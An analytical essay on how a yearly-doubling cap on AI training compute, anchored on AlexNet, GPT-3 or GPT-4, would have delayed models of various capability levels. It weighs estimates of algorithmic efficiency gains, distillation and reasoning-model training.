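The next table changes one assumption at a time from the worked example above (anchored on AlexNet, doubling yearly, a threefold efficiency gain and s = 0.5). The last two columns give the number of years between the earliest and latest resulting dates.

| Assumption | Range | GPT-3-level | GPT-4-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth the cap allows each year | 58% to tripling | 8.0 | 10.6 |
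| Compute-tied share, s | 0 to 1 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Anchor | AlexNet (2012) or ResNeXt-101 (2018) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4's training compute | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | – | 5.9 |
| Efficiency gain per year | 1.5-fold to 10-fold | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| AlexNet's training compute | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Whoever writes the rule chooses the growth rate and the anchor, so those rows show the effects of policy choices. Of the unknowns, s matters most. Even narrowing its range to 0.25–0.7 leaves three years of uncertainty in the arrival date of a GPT-3-level system and almost four for a GPT-4-level system.

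Researchers disagree about the efficiency rate, but it affects the arrival dates less than one might expect. A faster rate brings the model closer each year, but it also means that algorithms contributed more of the real progress, so the cap has more to slow down. At s = 1 these effects cancel exactly, so the rate does not change the dates. At s = 0 the second effect disappears, and the same range of rates moves the dates by 4.7 and 6 years.

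### What counts as GPT-4-level?

Models might match GPT-4's loss, test scores and perceived usefulness at quite different times.

Under the narrowest definition, a GPT-3-level or GPT-4-level system matches the original model's loss, and most of the evidence on scale-dependent algorithms is about loss. For test scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and more on easier ones. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale, Claude 2.0 gets 1.40 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. By the paper's conversion, GPT-4's score corresponds to software tasks that take a person about four minutes.

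On this measure, the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year, though estimates from different model families range from no fall to a 50-fold fall. At sixfold and s = 0, a GPT-4-level model arrives in May 2027 instead of December 2028. The same figures suggest that a doubling cap would have slowed capability growth only from 0.55 to 0.41 points a year. But the paper assumes that algorithms save the same factor at every size of run, which probably understates a cap's effect. With s = 0.5, a GPT-4-level model arrives in April 2031.

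A single score also hides differences between models. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability would suggest, and worse on one that uses images, so a developer under the cap might have matched GPT-4 at programming well before matching it at everything else. Developers can also train towards the tests. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, thinks this inflates estimates of progress only a little, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

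Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also inflates them. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. Such savings are possible only after someone has trained the stronger model.

Usefulness is the hardest measure to put a date on, because much of it comes from post-training. If post-training adds as much usefulness as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, it could bring a model as useful as the original GPT-3 forward by one or two years. This assumes that post-training works as well on models weaker than GPT-3, which is doubtful. None of these measures includes price or speed, which also matter to users.

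### If the cap counts better algorithms

All these dates assume the cap counts only the operations in a training run. Under a rule that limits effective compute, like the one in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, the early dates at s = 0 no longer apply, and s drops out of the calculation.

If such a rule had started at AlexNet and allowed one doubling a year, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, developers would have had to cover 9.47 orders of magnitude to reach GPT-3's level. A GPT-3-level model would arrive in March 2044 and a GPT-4-level model in September 2054. Both dates are later than the budget dates because the rule also counts algorithmic progress between 2012 and the real models toward the cap.

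The dates would then depend on the regulator's estimate of past algorithmic progress. If the estimate were 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold, a GPT-3-level model would be legal in 2040, four years sooner. In the comments on the proposal, one commenter suggested limiting improvement on a basket of benchmarks, which the proposal's author compared to how economists measure inflation. The author preferred to limit training compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit. The commenter later pointed out that developers would have a reason to move into new kinds of task that the basket didn't yet cover.

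## How much of the progress since GPT-4 would a cap have left alone?

Suppose a cap had started at GPT-4's training compute in March 2023 and doubled every year since. By a rough calculation, between 63% and 86% of the improvement in test scores from GPT-4 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would still have happened by September 2026. Training runs got bigger in those years, but most of the improvement came from better methods and data, and from models that work longer on each question.

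A cap that started in 2012 would have had a much larger effect. Under the AlexNet-anchored ceiling, nobody could have trained GPT-4 or the best-known models that have since matched it with less compute. Those later models are still the closest thing to an experiment on this question, because they show what newer methods can do with an older compute budget.

### Newer methods on older budgets

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b five years after GPT-3 and trained it with about the same amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated how much compute one of OpenAI's older models would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, based on how those models' MMLU scores rise with compute. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score fell two- to fivefold a year, or between 37-fold and 4,300-fold over the whole period.

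GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the newer model has 20.9 billion parameters and uses only 3.6 billion of them per token. With the same number of operations, it could train on nearly 50 times as much text.

DeepSeek-V3 is a similar case at a larger scale. It is a better model than Llama 3.1 405B but took about one-eleventh as many operations to train. The table shows several such models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Most of the figures are from Epoch AI. The score for GPT-6 Astra is from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and its training compute is from the New York Times.

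| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.3 × 10²² | 107 |
| phi-3-small | April 2024 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 121 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
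| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | 166 |

The elevenfold compute gap between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 overstates how much methods improved in the five months between them, because Meta's model used a lot of compute for its quality. GPT-4 is a fairer comparison. DeepSeek-V3 beat it 21 months later with 6.4 times less compute, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at least 2.8-fold a year.

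Josephson attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to its mixture of experts, a memory-saving form of attention, and arithmetic that uses fewer digits. Using fewer digits makes chips faster without reducing the number of operations, so it wouldn't help a developer under a cap measured in FLOP.

### How quickly GPT-4's level became cheaper

Phi-4, from Microsoft, scored higher than GPT-4 after 21 months with 23 times less compute, or about sixfold less each year. That is a single pair of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models. It first gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, chosen so that

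score = σ(α × (C − D))

fits the real scores as closely as possible. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The second step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Llama models, since Meta trained the sizes within each generation the same way. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) gives the paper's sixfold yearly saving in compute.

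The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 3.1 models alone gives a saving of about 20-fold a year. Estimating it from all models at once gives 2.7-fold, though this probably counts some of the benefit of better methods as a benefit of compute.

An appendix to the paper uses a simpler method. It takes all the models within a narrow range of capability and tracks how the least compute used by any of them fell over time. For the range from 1.4 to 1.7, which includes GPT-4 at 1.60, that minimum fell tenfold a year. Moving the range down by just 0.1 changes the estimate to 300-fold. Across all ten ranges, the estimates run from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The appendix also measures yearly capability gains at a fixed amount of compute, which were only 0.1 units near GPT-3's compute and 0.3 to 0.4 near GPT-4's.

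Aaron Scher of MIRI used much the same approach in December 2025, with a different index that averages ten tests. For each score from 5 to 60, in steps of five, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by 57-fold in an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores. The range of 16-fold to 60-fold comes from these two figures. Results vary widely between scores, with a fall of about 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45 but 2.1-fold for a score of 50. For a score of 20, close to GPT-4's 21.5, the fall was 8.6-fold a year.

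In the comments, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, suggested that the result was due to two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the point. Shah still thought the figures were too high, because newer models are trained more towards the tests, may have seen some of the questions, and often reason at length, which shifts computation from training to use. But he agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Scher forecast a 20-fold saving for the following year, close to Shah's forecast of about 13-fold.

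Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a fast rate of efficiency gains without fitting a trend line. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute, and was clearly better with reasoning switched on. The two models were also very close before post-training, so reasoning can't explain the whole saving in compute.

Three methods estimate that the training compute needed to reach GPT-4's level falls 6-fold, 8.6-fold and 10-fold a year. If those rates had held from March 2023 to December 2026, a GPT-4-level model would now need between 4 × 10²¹ and 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The AlexNet-anchored ceiling of 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP is within that range, which seems to contradict the estimate that a GPT-4-level model would arrive under that cap only in 2032 or 2033.

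### Models small enough for the 2012 cap

The limited evidence on models trained with so little compute suggests that they perform far below GPT-4. If that much compute were enough to reach GPT-4's level, somebody should have trained a very small model that does.

Microsoft trained Phi-2 with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, only 2.6 times what the AlexNet-anchored cap would allow today. Its ECI score is 107, about the same as that of LLaMA-33B, which Meta trained earlier in 2023 with nearly GPT-3's compute and somewhat better methods. Phi-2 is therefore probably at least GPT-3-level on tests. It used 13 times less compute than GPT-3 and came three and a half years later, so the compute needed to reach that level fell 2.1-fold a year. The cap would first have allowed a run of Phi-2's size in spring 2028, close to the estimate of 2027 or 2028 for a GPT-3-level model.

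That agreement may be partly luck. Phi-2's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 78 to 112. The Phi models also learned from large amounts of model-generated text. Google's Gemma 2B, published two months after Phi-2, used twice as much compute and scored only 94. Other differences between the two models could explain part of the gap, but a developer under the cap, with no strong model to generate training text, might well have scored closer to Gemma.

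Nanochat used far less training compute than the cap allows. It matches GPT-2 on a set of tests with 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The cap would have allowed a run of that size in December 2018, two months before OpenAI published GPT-2, so anyone who had the methods of 2026 could have reached GPT-2's level then.

### Learning from models that a cap would forbid

Scher included models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, reasoning that developers will always use the models that already exist. This makes sense for predicting how fast rivals catch up, but it's a serious problem when replaying history under the cap, because many of the stronger models wouldn't have existed.

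Epoch AI guessed from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed to train a model that keeps a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result, so it saved at most a factor of six in that case. The saving can be much larger on a single narrow test.

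Distillation also takes surprisingly little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with one-eleventh of the compute.

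The phi-3-small model shows how large the measured savings can be. It was trained with less compute than GPT-3, yet it scored within half a point of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI rates about four points below the original. Taken at face value, that is a hundredfold saving in 13 months. Better learning methods probably explain only a small part of it.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper tried to remove this effect by leaving out distilled models. The estimate barely changed, from fivefold with them to sixfold without them. Distillation may therefore matter less than critics think, but companies often don't disclose where their training text came from, so some of the models the paper kept probably learned from stronger ones too.

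Developers also copy methods that others have shown to work at a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 was meant to match, took ten times as much. Under a cap that ruled out o1, DeepSeek would have had to discover for itself that training a model to reason was worthwhile.

This objection applies least to models that were the best in the world when they came out, because they had no stronger public model to learn from. The clearest case is o1, which probably took less than 20% more compute to train than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Its ECI score is 143, compared with 129 for GPT-4o.

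DeepSeek-V3 falls somewhere in between. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, it learned partly from an early version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on one of its older models. A cap loose enough to allow DeepSeek-V3 would probably have allowed that version of R1 as well. Phi-3-small and gpt-oss-20b are the least reliable cases. Gpt-oss-20b is small, came late and may have learned from OpenAI's larger models.

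### What reasoning models gained

OpenAI made o1 by training a model that could already answer questions to work through problems step by step, rewarding it when the final answer was right. Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training compute would have given the same improvement. They fitted a curve of test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's earlier models, found the amount of compute that matched o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. The ratio was about nine on a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

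That is plausibly a bigger gain than the Transformer's, at least on these tests, and it took very little training compute. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 scores almost seven points higher than DeepSeek-V3 and took only about 6% more compute.

The gain is largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed no improvement. Benchmarks with little or no improvement included one for creative writing and one for guessing where a photograph was taken.

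Reasoning also changed how developers used their compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses round numbers to explain why. GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could bring a base model that cost $20 million to the same performance. OpenAI could have applied those methods to GPT-4.5, but under pressure from competitors it lacked the time, experiments and data to do so. It instead trained GPT-5 on roughly a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute, and GPT-5 scores 12 points higher.

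OpenAI's total use of compute didn't fall. Its spending on research and training compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with much of it going to experiments, which a cap on single runs would not restrict.

Epoch AI predicted that the pause in the growth of training runs would be short, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. That seems to have been right, since GPT-6 Astra used about two and a half times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

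Progress has been faster since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. That suggests reasoning accounts for more than half of the recent pace. But developers moved their best people and data to reasoning models, and the other models would probably have improved faster otherwise.

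Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, with growth rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The *Rosetta Stone* paper also finds a break in April 2024, but in simulated data with no acceleration, its method still reported one 38% of the time on average. Reasoning is still the most obvious cause, but it may not be the only one.

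### Would a cap count reinforcement learning?

Developers train reasoning models with a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a second step adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Anyone designing a growth cap has to decide whether the compute used for the attempts counts towards the limit.

Generating text takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. A rule that counts only training therefore misses a quarter of the total if a developer trains once on every attempt the model generates, and more than three quarters if the developer keeps one attempt in ten. The same rule would also miss the computation AlphaGo Zero used to play games against itself.

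Leaving post-training out of the cap would hardly have mattered for the first reasoning models, because it used around a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. But Epoch AI cites one estimate that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would match pre-training in eight months, and a cap that left it out would then miss half of the run's compute.

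A cap on training compute would not limit how long a finished model could run. Ho and Berg separated the gains from training and from longer thinking by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each accounts for roughly a factor of three, which is a little over a year and a half of growth under a cap that doubles every year.

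Longer thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as much text, which users have to pay for. Scher thinks this matters little when judging what a model makes possible, since a single task usually costs little. He cites a system that found working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah disagrees where models do ordinary paid work, because there the price decides whether anyone uses them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running models on benchmarks, which includes the extra text. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, and about threefold of that came from better algorithms. That is well below Scher's rates, which ignore the cost of use.

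### Reasoning on a weak base model

Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. In a hundred attempts, a model that solves one problem in ten will have about ten successes to learn from, while a model that solves one in a million will almost certainly have none. This supports Ho's doubt that reasoning training would have helped a model as weak as GPT-2.

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text written by R1, and the results give a rough idea of what small models can do with help. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 83.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model scored 62.1% and the smaller one 33.8%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. So a small model can learn to reason about school mathematics from a strong teacher, but it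 can't learn nearly as much science. Under the 2012 cap, no such teacher would have existed, and small models would have had to learn to reason through their own attempts.

Under a cap that started with AlexNet, reasoning models would probably still be years away. The cap would not allow a GPT-3-level model until 2027 or 2028, and OpenAI built o1 on a model better than GPT-4. Reasoning models for mathematics and programming might have come earlier, since a program can check the answers and researchers could have trained small models on those subjects alone. The cap would always have allowed developers to run models for longer, but that helps little until a model can make progress by thinking.

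### What later caps would have stopped

A cap that started later would have allowed most of these methods. The table shows when a doubling cap would first have allowed each model's training run, for three starting points.

| Model | Anchored on AlexNet, 2012 | Anchored on GPT-3, 2020 | Anchored on GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2035 | on time | on time |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2036 | on time | on time |
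| GPT-5 | 2039 | 2028 | on time |
| GPT-4.5 | 2042 | 2030 | 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2043 | 2032 | 2028 |

With the cap anchored on GPT-3, Kimi K2.5's training run would have used little more than a third of the compute allowed in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4. However, a capped world might not have had a model that good by then, because Kimi's developers could study, and perhaps train on, American models that used far more compute than this cap allows.

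The cap anchored on GPT-4 is the most relevant to progress since 2023, and it would have stopped little at first. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the compute used in the largest runs grew much faster. The cap would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5, unless GPT-5 depended on GPT-4.5. Ho thinks there is some chance that o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released before GPT-5, learned partly from GPT-4.5.

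The *Rosetta Stone* paper's value of k implies that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 9 points on the ECI scale. GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, which accounts for 4 of the 24 points between them. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, compute rose about 15-fold, which accounts for 10 or 11 of the 16 points. Over the whole period, larger runs account for about 15 of the 40 points and everything else for 25.

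By September 2026, the cap would have allowed about 11 times GPT-4's compute, instead of the 48 times that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. If methods had still improved as fast as they did, the best model would have gained 34 or 35 points over GPT-4, which is 86% of the actual 40-point gain. If all progress in methods had slowed in step with compute, it would have gained 25 points, or 63%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the shortfall equals five to thirteen months of progress.

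The evidence for these figures is weak. The estimate of k comes from twelve Llama models, most of them much smaller than GPT-5, and Epoch AI marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as "Speculative". If GPT-5 used ten times as much compute as estimated, larger runs would account for more than half of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 instead of less than a fifth. The total up to GPT-6 Astra wouldn't change, because it doesn't depend on GPT-5's compute. The cap would matter more each year it lasted, since the largest runs are growing quickly again.
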